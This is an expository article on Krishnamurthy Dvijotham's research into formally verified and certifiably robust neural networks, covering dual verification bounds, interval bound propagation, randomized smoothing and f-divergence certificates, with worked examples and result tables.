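# Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham on verified and certifiably robust neural networks

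## Dvijotham's career and his argument for checking AI against specifications

Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham is a machine-learning researcher who studies how to establish that an AI system will behave as its designers intend. Much of his work concerns neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, and the small, deliberate changes to an input that can make them fail. He has worked, nearly always with co-authors, on mathematical proofs that cover every input in a stated set, probabilistic guarantees, and tests that search for rare failures.

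### Posts and early work

Dvijotham is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he leads work on secure and trustworthy AI agents, which take a sequence of actions in some environment. This description comes from *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, a profile published by MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. According to the profile, he also co-founded DeepMind's robust and verified AI team and founded the AI security research team at ServiceNow Research, part of a workplace software company. Google has used his research in the Android Play Store, YouTube and Gemini, though the profile does not specify which methods.

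Recent papers help explain why many web pages still place Dvijotham at ServiceNow. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) listed him there as late as October 2025. By February 2026, *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) listed him at Google DeepMind, and ServiceNow's research staff page does not include him. Stackforce's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham*, a third-party career profile, dates his time at ServiceNow from June 2024 to July 2025 and his return to Google DeepMind to August 2025. These dates are compatible with the papers, since authors often list the employer they had when they did the work, but the profile is the only source for the exact month. According to the same profile, he studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay and then at the University of Washington, moved to Caltech and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory,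 and joined DeepMind in August 2017.

Before neural networks, Dvijotham worked on electric power grids and optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best way to steer a system over time. His entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham*, lists his 2014 thesis, *Automating Stochastic Optimal Control*, and many grid papers. One of these, *Error Bounds on the DC Power Flow Approximation* (Dvijotham and Molzahn, 2016), uses a technique he later applied to neural networks. Grid operators often replace the true, nonlinear power flow equations with a linear simplification called the DC approximation. Dvijotham and Molzahn wanted to find the largest gap between the true and approximate power at a given point of the grid, over all voltages and power injections within stated operating limits. This optimisation problem is nonconvex, so a search can get stuck at a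 local maximum that is not the largest. They therefore relaxed the problem, replacing the difficult constraints with looser, convex ones that a solver can handle reliably. The looser constraints admit every real operating state along with some impossible ones, so the maximum over them is a guaranteed upper bound on the true error. On a standard test grid with 14 connection points, or buses, and injections free to vary by 50%, the bound was within 6 megawatts of the worst case found by a local search. On a 118-bus grid, the gap stayed under 10 megawatts only while injections varied by less than 10%, and it grew quickly after that.

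### Networks, perturbations and specifications

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned offset b, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is to replace negative values with zero, so that the layer outputs max(0, Wz + b). An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and answers with the label that scores highest. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a large set of examples. It does much less to determine the network's answers on similar inputs outside that set.

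An adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make the model err, exploits this. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After changes of at most 0.0078 per pixel, the classifier labels it a race car, also with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for a person to notice.

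A computer can check that the second answer is wrong only if someone has written down what the classifier should have done. A specification is a precise statement of how a system's outputs must relate to its inputs. For the sloth, it could require that the score for "sloth" exceed the score for every other label on every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of the photograph x by at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation radius, and the classifier above violates this specification at ε = 0.0078. A specification can also require an output to rise with an input. For instance, a network f that estimates house prices should give a higher estimate when the floor area grows and everything else stays the same, so f(x′) > f(x) whenever x′ exceeds x in floor area and matches it in every other entry. This specification needs no labels and can cover every house the network might be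 given, whereas the sloth specification constrains the network only near one photograph whose label is already known.

Testing, attacking and proving are different ways to check whether a specification holds. In the sloth example, let v(x′) be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score for "sloth". The specification holds exactly when M, the largest value of v(x′) over all allowed x′, is negative.

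Testing checks the results on a sample of inputs. Attacking searches for the input that makes v as large as possible. If the search finds a value of zero or more, it has found a failure. If it doesn't, M may still be positive at an input the search missed, because an attack only gives a lower limit on M. Proving computes a number U that M cannot exceed. If U is negative, no allowed input can break the specification. If U is zero or more, the network may violate the specification, or the calculation may have been too loose to prove that it doesn't. A verifier of this kind is sound, meaning its proofs are always right, but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some properties that are true.

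Testing every possible input is infeasible. A small 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could take only three values, there would be about 10^374 images to check.

The grid paper reports all of these quantities together. For each setting, Dvijotham and Molzahn drew 1,000 random operating points, ran a local search for the worst case, and used a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the error. Deliberately chosen injections could produce much larger errors than random ones, which is the reason to attack a system as well as test it. But on the 30-bus grid, some of the random draws produced larger errors than the local search did, because the search had stopped at a smaller local maximum. A failed attack alone therefore doesn't show whether the system is safe or the attack was poor.

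### The 2019 article

Pushmeet Kohli, Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal made the case for checking AI systems against specifications in a post on DeepMind's website on 28 March 2019. They took their central definition from software engineering, where a bug is "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification". Machine learning researchers had mostly not used this idea. They usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another, which measures its average performance. Under the software definition, a network can do very well on that test and still have bugs, and nobody can look for most of them until somebody has written the specification.

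Kohli and colleagues gave the field three tasks. One was to test more efficiently by searching systematically for worst-case outcomes. Their main evidence came from image classifiers, where many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. They wanted the same kind of search for agents, and pointed out that it would also catch failures that occur without an attacker, such as when an agent generalises badly.

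Ordinary training can produce a network that violates a specification even when data is plentiful, so they proposed training the network to satisfy the specification too. They preferred to compute an upper limit on the worst violation and train the network to lower it, because training against attacks can miss the worst case and make the network look more consistent with the specification than it is. Their approach works if the limit is quick to compute and changes smoothly enough with the network's weights. Their example was interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. They reported that, contrary to what researchers had believed, this simple method achieved strong results on two standard image collections.

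The authors turned last to proof, because testing cannot guarantee anything about inputs it has not reached. They described the 2016 grid paper's approach in a new setting. It first states verification as a search for the largest violation of the specification, then uses duality theory to compute an upper bound on that violation with a manageable amount of computation. They stated that the method is sound but incomplete.

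The article closes with four hopes for future work. Learned attackers and verifiers might adapt to the network being checked, so that checking methods scale with the systems. Engineers should have public tools that reveal likely failures before release, which would require some standardisation. Research should move beyond small changes to images and study properties that matter directly in the world. Since correct behaviour is often hard to specify, future systems should be able to start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from people's evaluations of their behaviour.

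That last hope is hard to reconcile with the others. Suppose a model infers a specification from feedback, and a verifier then proves that an agent obeys it. The proof shows only that the agent follows the inferred rule. The evidence that the rule captures what people wanted would be a finite collection of human judgements, much like the average-case evidence that the authors considered inadequate. The article has no answer to this. It may not need one if people can read and correct the learned rule, but that is a lot to assume for agents that the article describes as "exhibiting complex behaviors" in unstructured environments.

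### The argument in four premises

Kohli and his co-authors did not number their steps. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument, and the wording is not theirs.

1. In high-stakes uses, rare failures matter.
2. Average-case tests and weak attacks miss rare failures.
3. People can write the behaviour they want as a specification.
4. Researchers can check specifications on networks large enough to be useful.

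If all four hold, then anyone building AI for high-stakes use should check it against specifications and should not rely on its average accuracy.

The authors stated the first premise without reservation, and arithmetic supports it. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times in ten million. The same failure rate also supports the second premise, because a test on 10,000 random inputs would miss such a failure 99 times out of 100. An attacker makes matters worse because they can choose the input and don't have to wait for a failure to happen by chance.

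The second premise is well supported for image classifiers, the subject of most of the research at the time. But it concerns weak attacks, so a reader could accept it and conclude that the remedy is stronger attacks rather than proofs. The authors reply that no amount of testing gives a formal guarantee. That is true, and it has some practical importance because some models that passed one attack failed badly under a better one. How much a guarantee adds to testing with a very good attack still depends on how hard it is to obtain and whether the proved statement is the one that matters.

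Dvijotham and his co-authors qualified the third premise when they wrote that specifications of correct behaviour are "often difficult to precisely state". All three of their tasks depend on this premise, since even an attack needs a definition of failure to aim at. Robustness to small perturbations is unusually easy to specify, so success there is weak evidence about harder cases. Dvijotham evidently still regards the question as open, since the research projects he currently offers through MATS include working out what can and cannot be formally specified.

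The authors hedged the fourth premise most. They noted that existing verification algorithms "do not easily scale to modern deep learning systems despite impressive progress", and the networks they had in mind contained up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Dvijotham returned to the difficulty in a 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the talk's abstract, *Neural Network Verification*, he wrote that finding algorithms that are both scalable and tight had remained a challenge, where tight means able to prove properties whenever they are true. He also promised results on networks "previously considered out of reach".

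The grid paper helps show why the two aims conflict. Computing the ceiling took about one minute for 14 buses and 75 minutes for 118, and roughly 98% of the time on the larger grid went into tightening the ranges of the variables. Skipping that work would have saved most of the time but produced a looser ceiling. The problem persisted after Dvijotham moved to ServiceNow. While he was there, the company's research group published *Securing AI for the enterprise* (2024), a collectively signed statement that called a mathematical guarantee of security the "holy grail" and judged the adversarial-example problem "nowhere close to being solved". It left open whether fundamental limits prevent broader guarantees.

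In the Los Alamos abstract, Dvijotham motivated verification by pointing to the failures that occur when a network is used in an environment different from the one in which it was trained, but he did not develop a further difficulty this raises. A proof covers only the inputs in its stated set, and a set of tiny perturbations around familiar photographs does not contain pictures from a new camera or a different season. Verification can address these failures only if somebody describes in advance the range of inputs the network will receive in deployment, and a faster or tighter algorithm does not supply that description.

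## Proving that a network obeys a specification for every allowed input

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues showed how to compute U, the upper limit on the largest violation M, for feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction. Their method relaxes the network's equations, much as Dvijotham's grid paper relaxed the power flow equations, and works with almost any nonlinear function between the layers.

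### The dual method

The method handles specifications of the form c·y + d ≤ 0, where y is the list of the network's outputs, c is a fixed list of numbers and d is a fixed number. For the sloth photograph, c has a 1 for one wrong label, a −1 for "sloth" and zeros elsewhere, so the expression is the wrong label's output minus the output for "sloth". The verifier repeats the check for each wrong label.

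Layer k computes zₖ = Wₖxₖ + bₖ from its input xₖ and outputs xₖ₊₁ = h(zₖ), where h is the nonlinear function. M is the largest value of c·y + d that an allowed input can produce under these equations. Finding M exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

The dual method drops the equations and charges a price for breaking them. Every xₖ and zₖ becomes a free variable, confined only to a range that is certain to contain its true value. For each layer, the quantity to maximise gains two penalty terms:

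μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖxₖ − bₖ) + λₖ·(xₖ₊₁ − h(zₖ))

The multipliers μₖ and λₖ are lists of numbers that set the penalty for breaking each equation. The maximum of the new expression is U, the dual bound.

U is a valid upper bound on M for any choice of multipliers, though a bad choice can make it too large to be useful. When the network runs on an allowed input, its equations hold, so every bracket is zero and the new expression equals the true violation. The relaxed problem includes all these runs, so its maximum can't be lower than M.

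Dropping the equations also makes the maximum easy to find. No constraint links one neuron to another, and each term in the sum involves only one neuron, so the verifier can maximise each term separately. It sets each entry of xₖ to the top of its range if the entry's coefficient is positive and to the bottom otherwise. For each entry of zₖ, it maximises μz − λh(z) over a single number z. If h is the ReLU function, max(0, z), this expression consists of straight pieces that meet at zero, so the verifier only has to compare its values at the two ends of the range and at zero.

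The remaining task is to choose good multipliers. U is a convex function of them, so a downhill search cannot get trapped in a local minimum that isn't global. The bound is valid even if the search stops early.

For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the answer to a linear program that Ehlers published in 2017, so the dual method can prove nothing that Ehlers's program could not. A linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with zero in between, Ehlers's program replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a triangle in which the output must be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle's corners are the three points that the dual method compares. The dual method's advantages are that it covers other nonlinear functions and needs no linear-programming solver.

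### Two worked examples

An example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The specification is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5 ≤ 0. The two neurons add up to |x|, which is at most 1, so the maximum of the left side is M = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the specification holds for every allowed input.

Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs to the two neurons. The equations to relax are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The ReLU outputs go straight into the specification, so they need no penalty of their own, and the relaxed expression is

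ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.5 + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ + x)

where x, z₁ and z₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1.

With both multipliers at zero, the maximum occurs at z₁ = z₂ = 1 and gives U = 0.5, which does not prove the specification. No real input produces that combination, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Setting both multipliers to −1/2 cancels the terms in x. Each neuron then contributes ReLU(z) − z/2, which equals 0.5 at z = −1, 0 at z = 0 and 0.5 at z = 1, so U = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. This proves the specification, and the bound is exact.

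The second example defeats the method. Let two separate neurons compute the same thing, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and let the specification be h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.25 ≤ 0. Since the left side is really −ReLU(x) − 0.25, it never exceeds −0.25. The relaxed expression is

ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) − 0.25 + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ − x)

The first neuron contributes the largest of −μ₁, 0 and 1 + μ₁, which is at least 0.5 for every μ₁. The second neuron and the terms in x each contribute at least 0. U is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for any choice of multipliers, and it equals 0.25 when μ₁ = −1/2 and μ₂ = 1/2. The relaxation constrains each neuron separately, so it allows h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0 at the same input x = 0, even though the two neurons always have equal outputs.

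A verifier can recover the proof by splitting the problem. For x between −1 and 0 both neurons output zero, and for x between 0 and 1 both output x. Each half contains only linear functions, and the best dual bound on each is −0.25. This method is called branch and bound, and leading verifiers now combine it with fast bounds. But every split can double the number of cases, and a large network may need many splits.

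### What the method could verify

For ReLU networks, the method offered nothing new over Ehlers's program, so Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated their image experiments on smooth nonlinear functions. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong label. The bounds were nearly tight for changes of up to about two brightness steps per pixel. They also tried networks trained against attacks and obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They called the quality of the CIFAR-10 model "rather poor".

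Two of their experiments went beyond the labels of single images. In one, a classifier predicted whether a software repository would exceed 40 commits within 250 days, and the method bounded how often the prediction could flip over time if an attacker altered the inputs by up to 3%. In the other, an attacker divided a fixed amount of change between two images of handwritten digits, and the method bounded how far the sum of the predicted digits could differ from the true sum. Both tasks are small, but they are better evidence that people can write useful specifications than another result about a single image's label would be.

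Dvijotham and co-authors later extended verification to more kinds of specification. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) verified properties that are not linear in the network's outputs, such as conservation of energy in a learned model of a physical system. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) addressed specifications about probabilities, such as the requirement that a network with random components remain uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They replaced the numerical multipliers with functions and proved that the best choice of functions makes the bound exact, although finding those functions can be intractable.

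Another extension addressed networks trained without verification in mind. A semidefinite relaxation represents products of pairs of neuron values, so it can capture some of the dependence between neurons that a linear program misses, but earlier versions needed too much memory for all but small networks. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) reduced the memory needed to an amount proportional to the number of neurons. The share of images they could prove robust rose from 1% to 88% on one network for handwritten digits, and from 6% to 40% on one for CIFAR-10. The networks were unchanged, so the earlier figures were low mostly because the verifier was weak.

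### Training a network to be provable

A better verifier cannot fix a network that violates its specification. Training the network to lower the bound can help, but this requires computing a bound for every training example at every step, and running the dual search each time would be far too slow.

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues trained a second network to output the multipliers. The proofs remain valid because any multipliers give a valid bound, so the second network's errors can only loosen the bound. The standard measure of success is the verified error rate, the share of test examples that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove safe up to the perturbation radius ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rate at ε = 0.1 was 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for an earlier method by Kolter and Wong.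 On CIFAR-10, the rate at ε = 0.03 was 73.33%.

A result in the same paper suggests that the multipliers mattered less than one might expect. Setting them all to zero reduces the method to plain interval arithmetic. Among versions trained purely to satisfy the specification, zero multipliers gave a verified error bound of 72.21% on CIFAR-10, and the best learned multipliers lowered it only to 70.79%.

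Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, followed this up with interval bound propagation (IBP). For a linear layer, IBP turns each neuron's lower limit l and upper limit u into a centre m = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2, and updates them:

m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The new limits are m′ − r′ and m′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both limits. In the first worked example this gives each neuron the range from 0 to 1, and hence the same useless bound of 0.5 as zero multipliers. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

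At the last layer, IBP combines the lowest possible score for the true label with the highest possible score for every other label. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

loss = κ·(loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ)·(loss on these worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1, which ignores the specification, and gradually lowers it, typically to 1/2. It also raises ε slowly from zero to its target. Starting at the full ε makes the early bounds enormous, and the paper's comparisons showed that the gradual increase was necessary.

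The results were the best of their time in most settings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error rate fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. Gowal and colleagues computed their rates with an exact solver and counted an image as a failure if the solver ran out of time. They also trained the first network with a non-trivial guarantee on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Its verified error rate was 93.87% at ε = 1/255.

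The method also transferred to text. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, including Dvijotham, 2019) used it to verify robustness to every allowed swap of a word for a synonym, or of one character for another. The resulting classifiers had much higher verified accuracy and only slightly lower ordinary accuracy. The guarantee covers only the allowed swaps, not paraphrases.

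### Why loose bounds trained better networks

Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but training can change the network until they are tight. On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP alone gave a verified error rate of 68.44%, and the exact solver could only reduce it to 67.96%. IBP's speed also let the DeepMind team train larger networks and try many more settings. On a small digit network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the rival method of Wong and colleagues.

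This doesn't fully explain why training with tighter bounds often gives worse results even when a team has enough compute to use them. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite work by Jovanović and colleagues that attributes the effect to a loss that is harder to minimise, because tighter relaxations can make it jump or change sharply as the weights change. One exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the rival method beat IBP in 2018. More recently, researchers have tried to smooth the loss so that tight bounds can be used in training.

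IBP greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, most clearly on ImageNet. The IBP network misclassified 84.04% of images with no attacker present, while a normally trained one misclassified 48.84%. Attacks raised the IBP network's error to 90.88%, so its true worst-case error lies between that figure and the verified error rate of 93.87%. A better verifier could therefore lower the verified rate by at most three percentage points. Most of the verified error comes from the network being a poor classifier.

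Expressive losses, which De Palma, Bunel, Dvijotham and others introduced in 2024, reduce this drawback. A parameter α moves the training loss continuously from the loss under an attack (α = 0) to the IBP loss (α = 1). Between these values, the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper limit on the worst case, which is acceptable because a separate verifier provides the guarantee after training.

De Palma (2026) retested one of these losses in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 79.83% ordinary accuracy and 63.51% certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error rate. Plain IBP reached 67.49% and 55.99% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 8/255, the loss had higher ordinary accuracy than plain IBP but about the same certified accuracy.

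### Exact guarantees in 2026

The 2018 IBP figures are out of date, but progress since then has been uneven. The table gives verified error rates when an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε.

| Images and ε | IBP in 2018 | Lowest rate in the 2026 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.05% | 6.02% (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.98% | 34.92% (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.96% | 59.61% (SortNet, reported by Melis and colleagues) |
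| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 93.87% | 85.88% (De Palma) |

SortNet uses a specialised architecture. Among ReLU networks, the best rate for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 64.16%, less than four points below the 2018 figure. Both 2026 papers improved their results by distillation, in which a network trained only against attacks serves as a teacher for the network that the verifier later checks.

Choosing the student over the teacher currently means giving up accuracy to get proofs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher of Melis and colleagues classified 73.55% of images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 41.99%. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved none of the first ten robust. The student classified only 53.69% correctly and withstood the attacks on 36.69%, but had a proof for 35.84%. An engineer who chooses the student therefore loses about 20 points of accuracy, and some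 resistance to known attacks, in exchange for certainty about roughly a third of the images. That is a poor trade for most products, though it could be sensible where a single successful attack would do great harm.

Much larger networks have a different kind of guarantee, based on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If the right label's score exceeds the next highest score by a margin m, and that margin has Lipschitz constant K, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, checking an input then takes no more computation than running the network once. The hard part is building an accurate network whose K is known and small.

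Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, did this with networks of one and two billion parameters. Their weight matrices preserve distances exactly, so no layer can magnify a perturbation. On ImageNet, the larger network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. An earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 37.6% certified accuracy under the same conditions, so the gain was under four points for a network more than twenty times the size.

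These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because Hu and colleagues measure a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one brightness step gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, roughly ten times the radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius.

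For networks built without such constraints, the annual competition between verifiers indicates the scale of the problems being attempted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 553 networks, the largest of which is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The organisers set problems of this size, but that does not mean verifiers can routinely solve them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound. The runner-up's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

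The competition also shows that a mathematical proof about a network may not hold when the program runs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary of a specification can satisfy it in the proof yet violate it in practice. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on counterexamples this year, but concede that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

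Most language models use attention to relate the words of a text to one another, and it remains a serious obstacle. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, every standard layer except attention has a Lipschitz constant, and Hu and colleagues left attention out of their design because they had no simple way to control it. The competition's image classifiers that use attention had at most 76,000 parameters, and its sentence classifier had about 4,000.

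## Guarantees based on probability: added noise, prediction sets and deferral

Exact verifiers need a network's weights and a way to bound every layer, which makes large networks and attention layers hard to verify. Randomized smoothing only runs the network on inputs and records the answers, so the same procedure applies to a network of any size or a chain of several programs, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

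### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier, g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change. Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy of x with probability at least p. Many classifiers fit that description. Cohen and colleagues looked for the one that a shift by δ hurts most, and found that its decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles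 to δ. After the shift, this worst classifier gives the original answer with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The original answer keeps its majority if this number exceeds one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 at p = 0.9, and 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.5 lowers the worst-case probability to 0.61, so the answer stays the same. A perturbation of norm 0.7 lowers it to 0.45, so the answer could change to the other class.

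The proof holds for any classifier f. R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because any longer perturbation changes the smoothed answer of some classifier with the same vote shares.

Unlike an exact proof, this guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g and not the original classifier f, so an engineer who certifies g and then ships f to save time has no guarantee. It is also uncertain, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit on its probability, which they substituted for p in the formula. At their settings, the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image.

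The deployed classifier also has to vote with a limited number of copies, and it abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can make it abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie.

The sampling is slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for a set of 50,000. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the confidence limit on p stays slightly below 1, so R is at most about 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. With the best σ for each radius, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and on 12% at radius 3.0. The classifier they used for the larger radius had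 an ordinary accuracy of only 44%. Still, no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

### The f-divergence framework

Cohen and colleagues had to find the worst classifier for one kind of noise, and that step becomes difficult when the noise or the perturbation has a more complicated shape. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, replaced it with a general recipe. An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution ν′ is from another, ν:

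D(ν′‖ν) = the average, over draws from ν, of f(ν′/ν)

Here ν′/ν is the ratio of the two probability densities, and f is now any convex function with f(1) = 0, rather than the classifier. The divergence between identical distributions is therefore zero.

Let ν be the distribution of noisy copies of x, and ν′ the distribution of noisy copies of a perturbed input. The user first computes an upper bound τ on the divergence between ν and ν′ over all allowed perturbations. The user then finds the winning class's smallest possible lead over the runner-up across every distribution within τ of ν, including many that no real perturbation produces. If that lead is not negative, the answer is certified. This is another convex relaxation, like the ones Dvijotham used for power grids and networks, so the certificate is sound. When the user knows only the vote shares, the three unknowns in the search are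 the new shares of the winner, the runner-up and everything else.

The certified radius depends on the choice of divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(u) = u log u, is easy to compute and equals ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) for two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie ‖δ‖ apart. In the two-class case, lowering a vote share from 0.9 to one half requires a divergence of at least −½ ln(4 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.51. At σ = 0.5 this certifies a radius of about 0.51, which is valid but smaller than the 0.64 that the exact argument gives. Another family, the hockey-stick divergences, can give the full 0.64. For a chosen number β, these measure how far the probability of an event under ν′ can exceed β times its probability under ν. Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that the 2020 paper proved that hockey-stick divergences with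 well-chosen values of β recover the best possible certificate.

A user can therefore handle a new kind of noise or perturbation by supplying a new τ, without needing a new proof. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues tested the method on several image tasks and an audio task, and it improved on earlier methods in either computing time or certified robustness.

Others have since applied the framework beyond noisy images. *CRFL* (2021) applied it to noise on a model's parameters in federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data. Rose and Oprea used it against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. They trained thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with added noise, and combined their predictions by voting. Random sampling combined with noise produces a mixture of too many distributions for the direct worst-case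 argument, so Rose and Oprea bounded the divergence for groups of similar distributions and averaged the results.

In one test on a two-class set of handwritten digits, the attacker could alter the test image and 2% of the training images, each by an ℓ2 norm of up to 1. Certified accuracy stayed above 45%, while an earlier method certified nothing useful once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. This is a real advance, but a classifier that always gives the same answer is immune to poisoning and would be right about half the time on such a task.

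### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Smoothing only works if the underlying classifier can classify noisy images correctly, and ordinary classifiers are rarely trained on them. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, which reduced accuracy. Salman and colleagues instead trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), with Dvijotham as third author, found that existing diffusion models can serve as the denoiser, so it doesn't have to be trained either.

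A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Training uses images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, for many values of α. To use the model for smoothing, Carlini and colleagues pick the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy copy by √α, and use the model to estimate the clean image. The guarantee needs no new proof, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

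They run the diffusion model for only one step on each copy, although generating an image normally takes many. More steps produce sharper pictures, but the model fills in details that were not in the original. Those details can change what the picture shows, so the blurrier result of a single step is easier to classify correctly.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. The table compares the ready-made models with the best earlier results that Carlini and colleagues list.

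| Images and ℓ2 radius | Ready-made diffusion model and classifier | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 32.1% | 39.8% |

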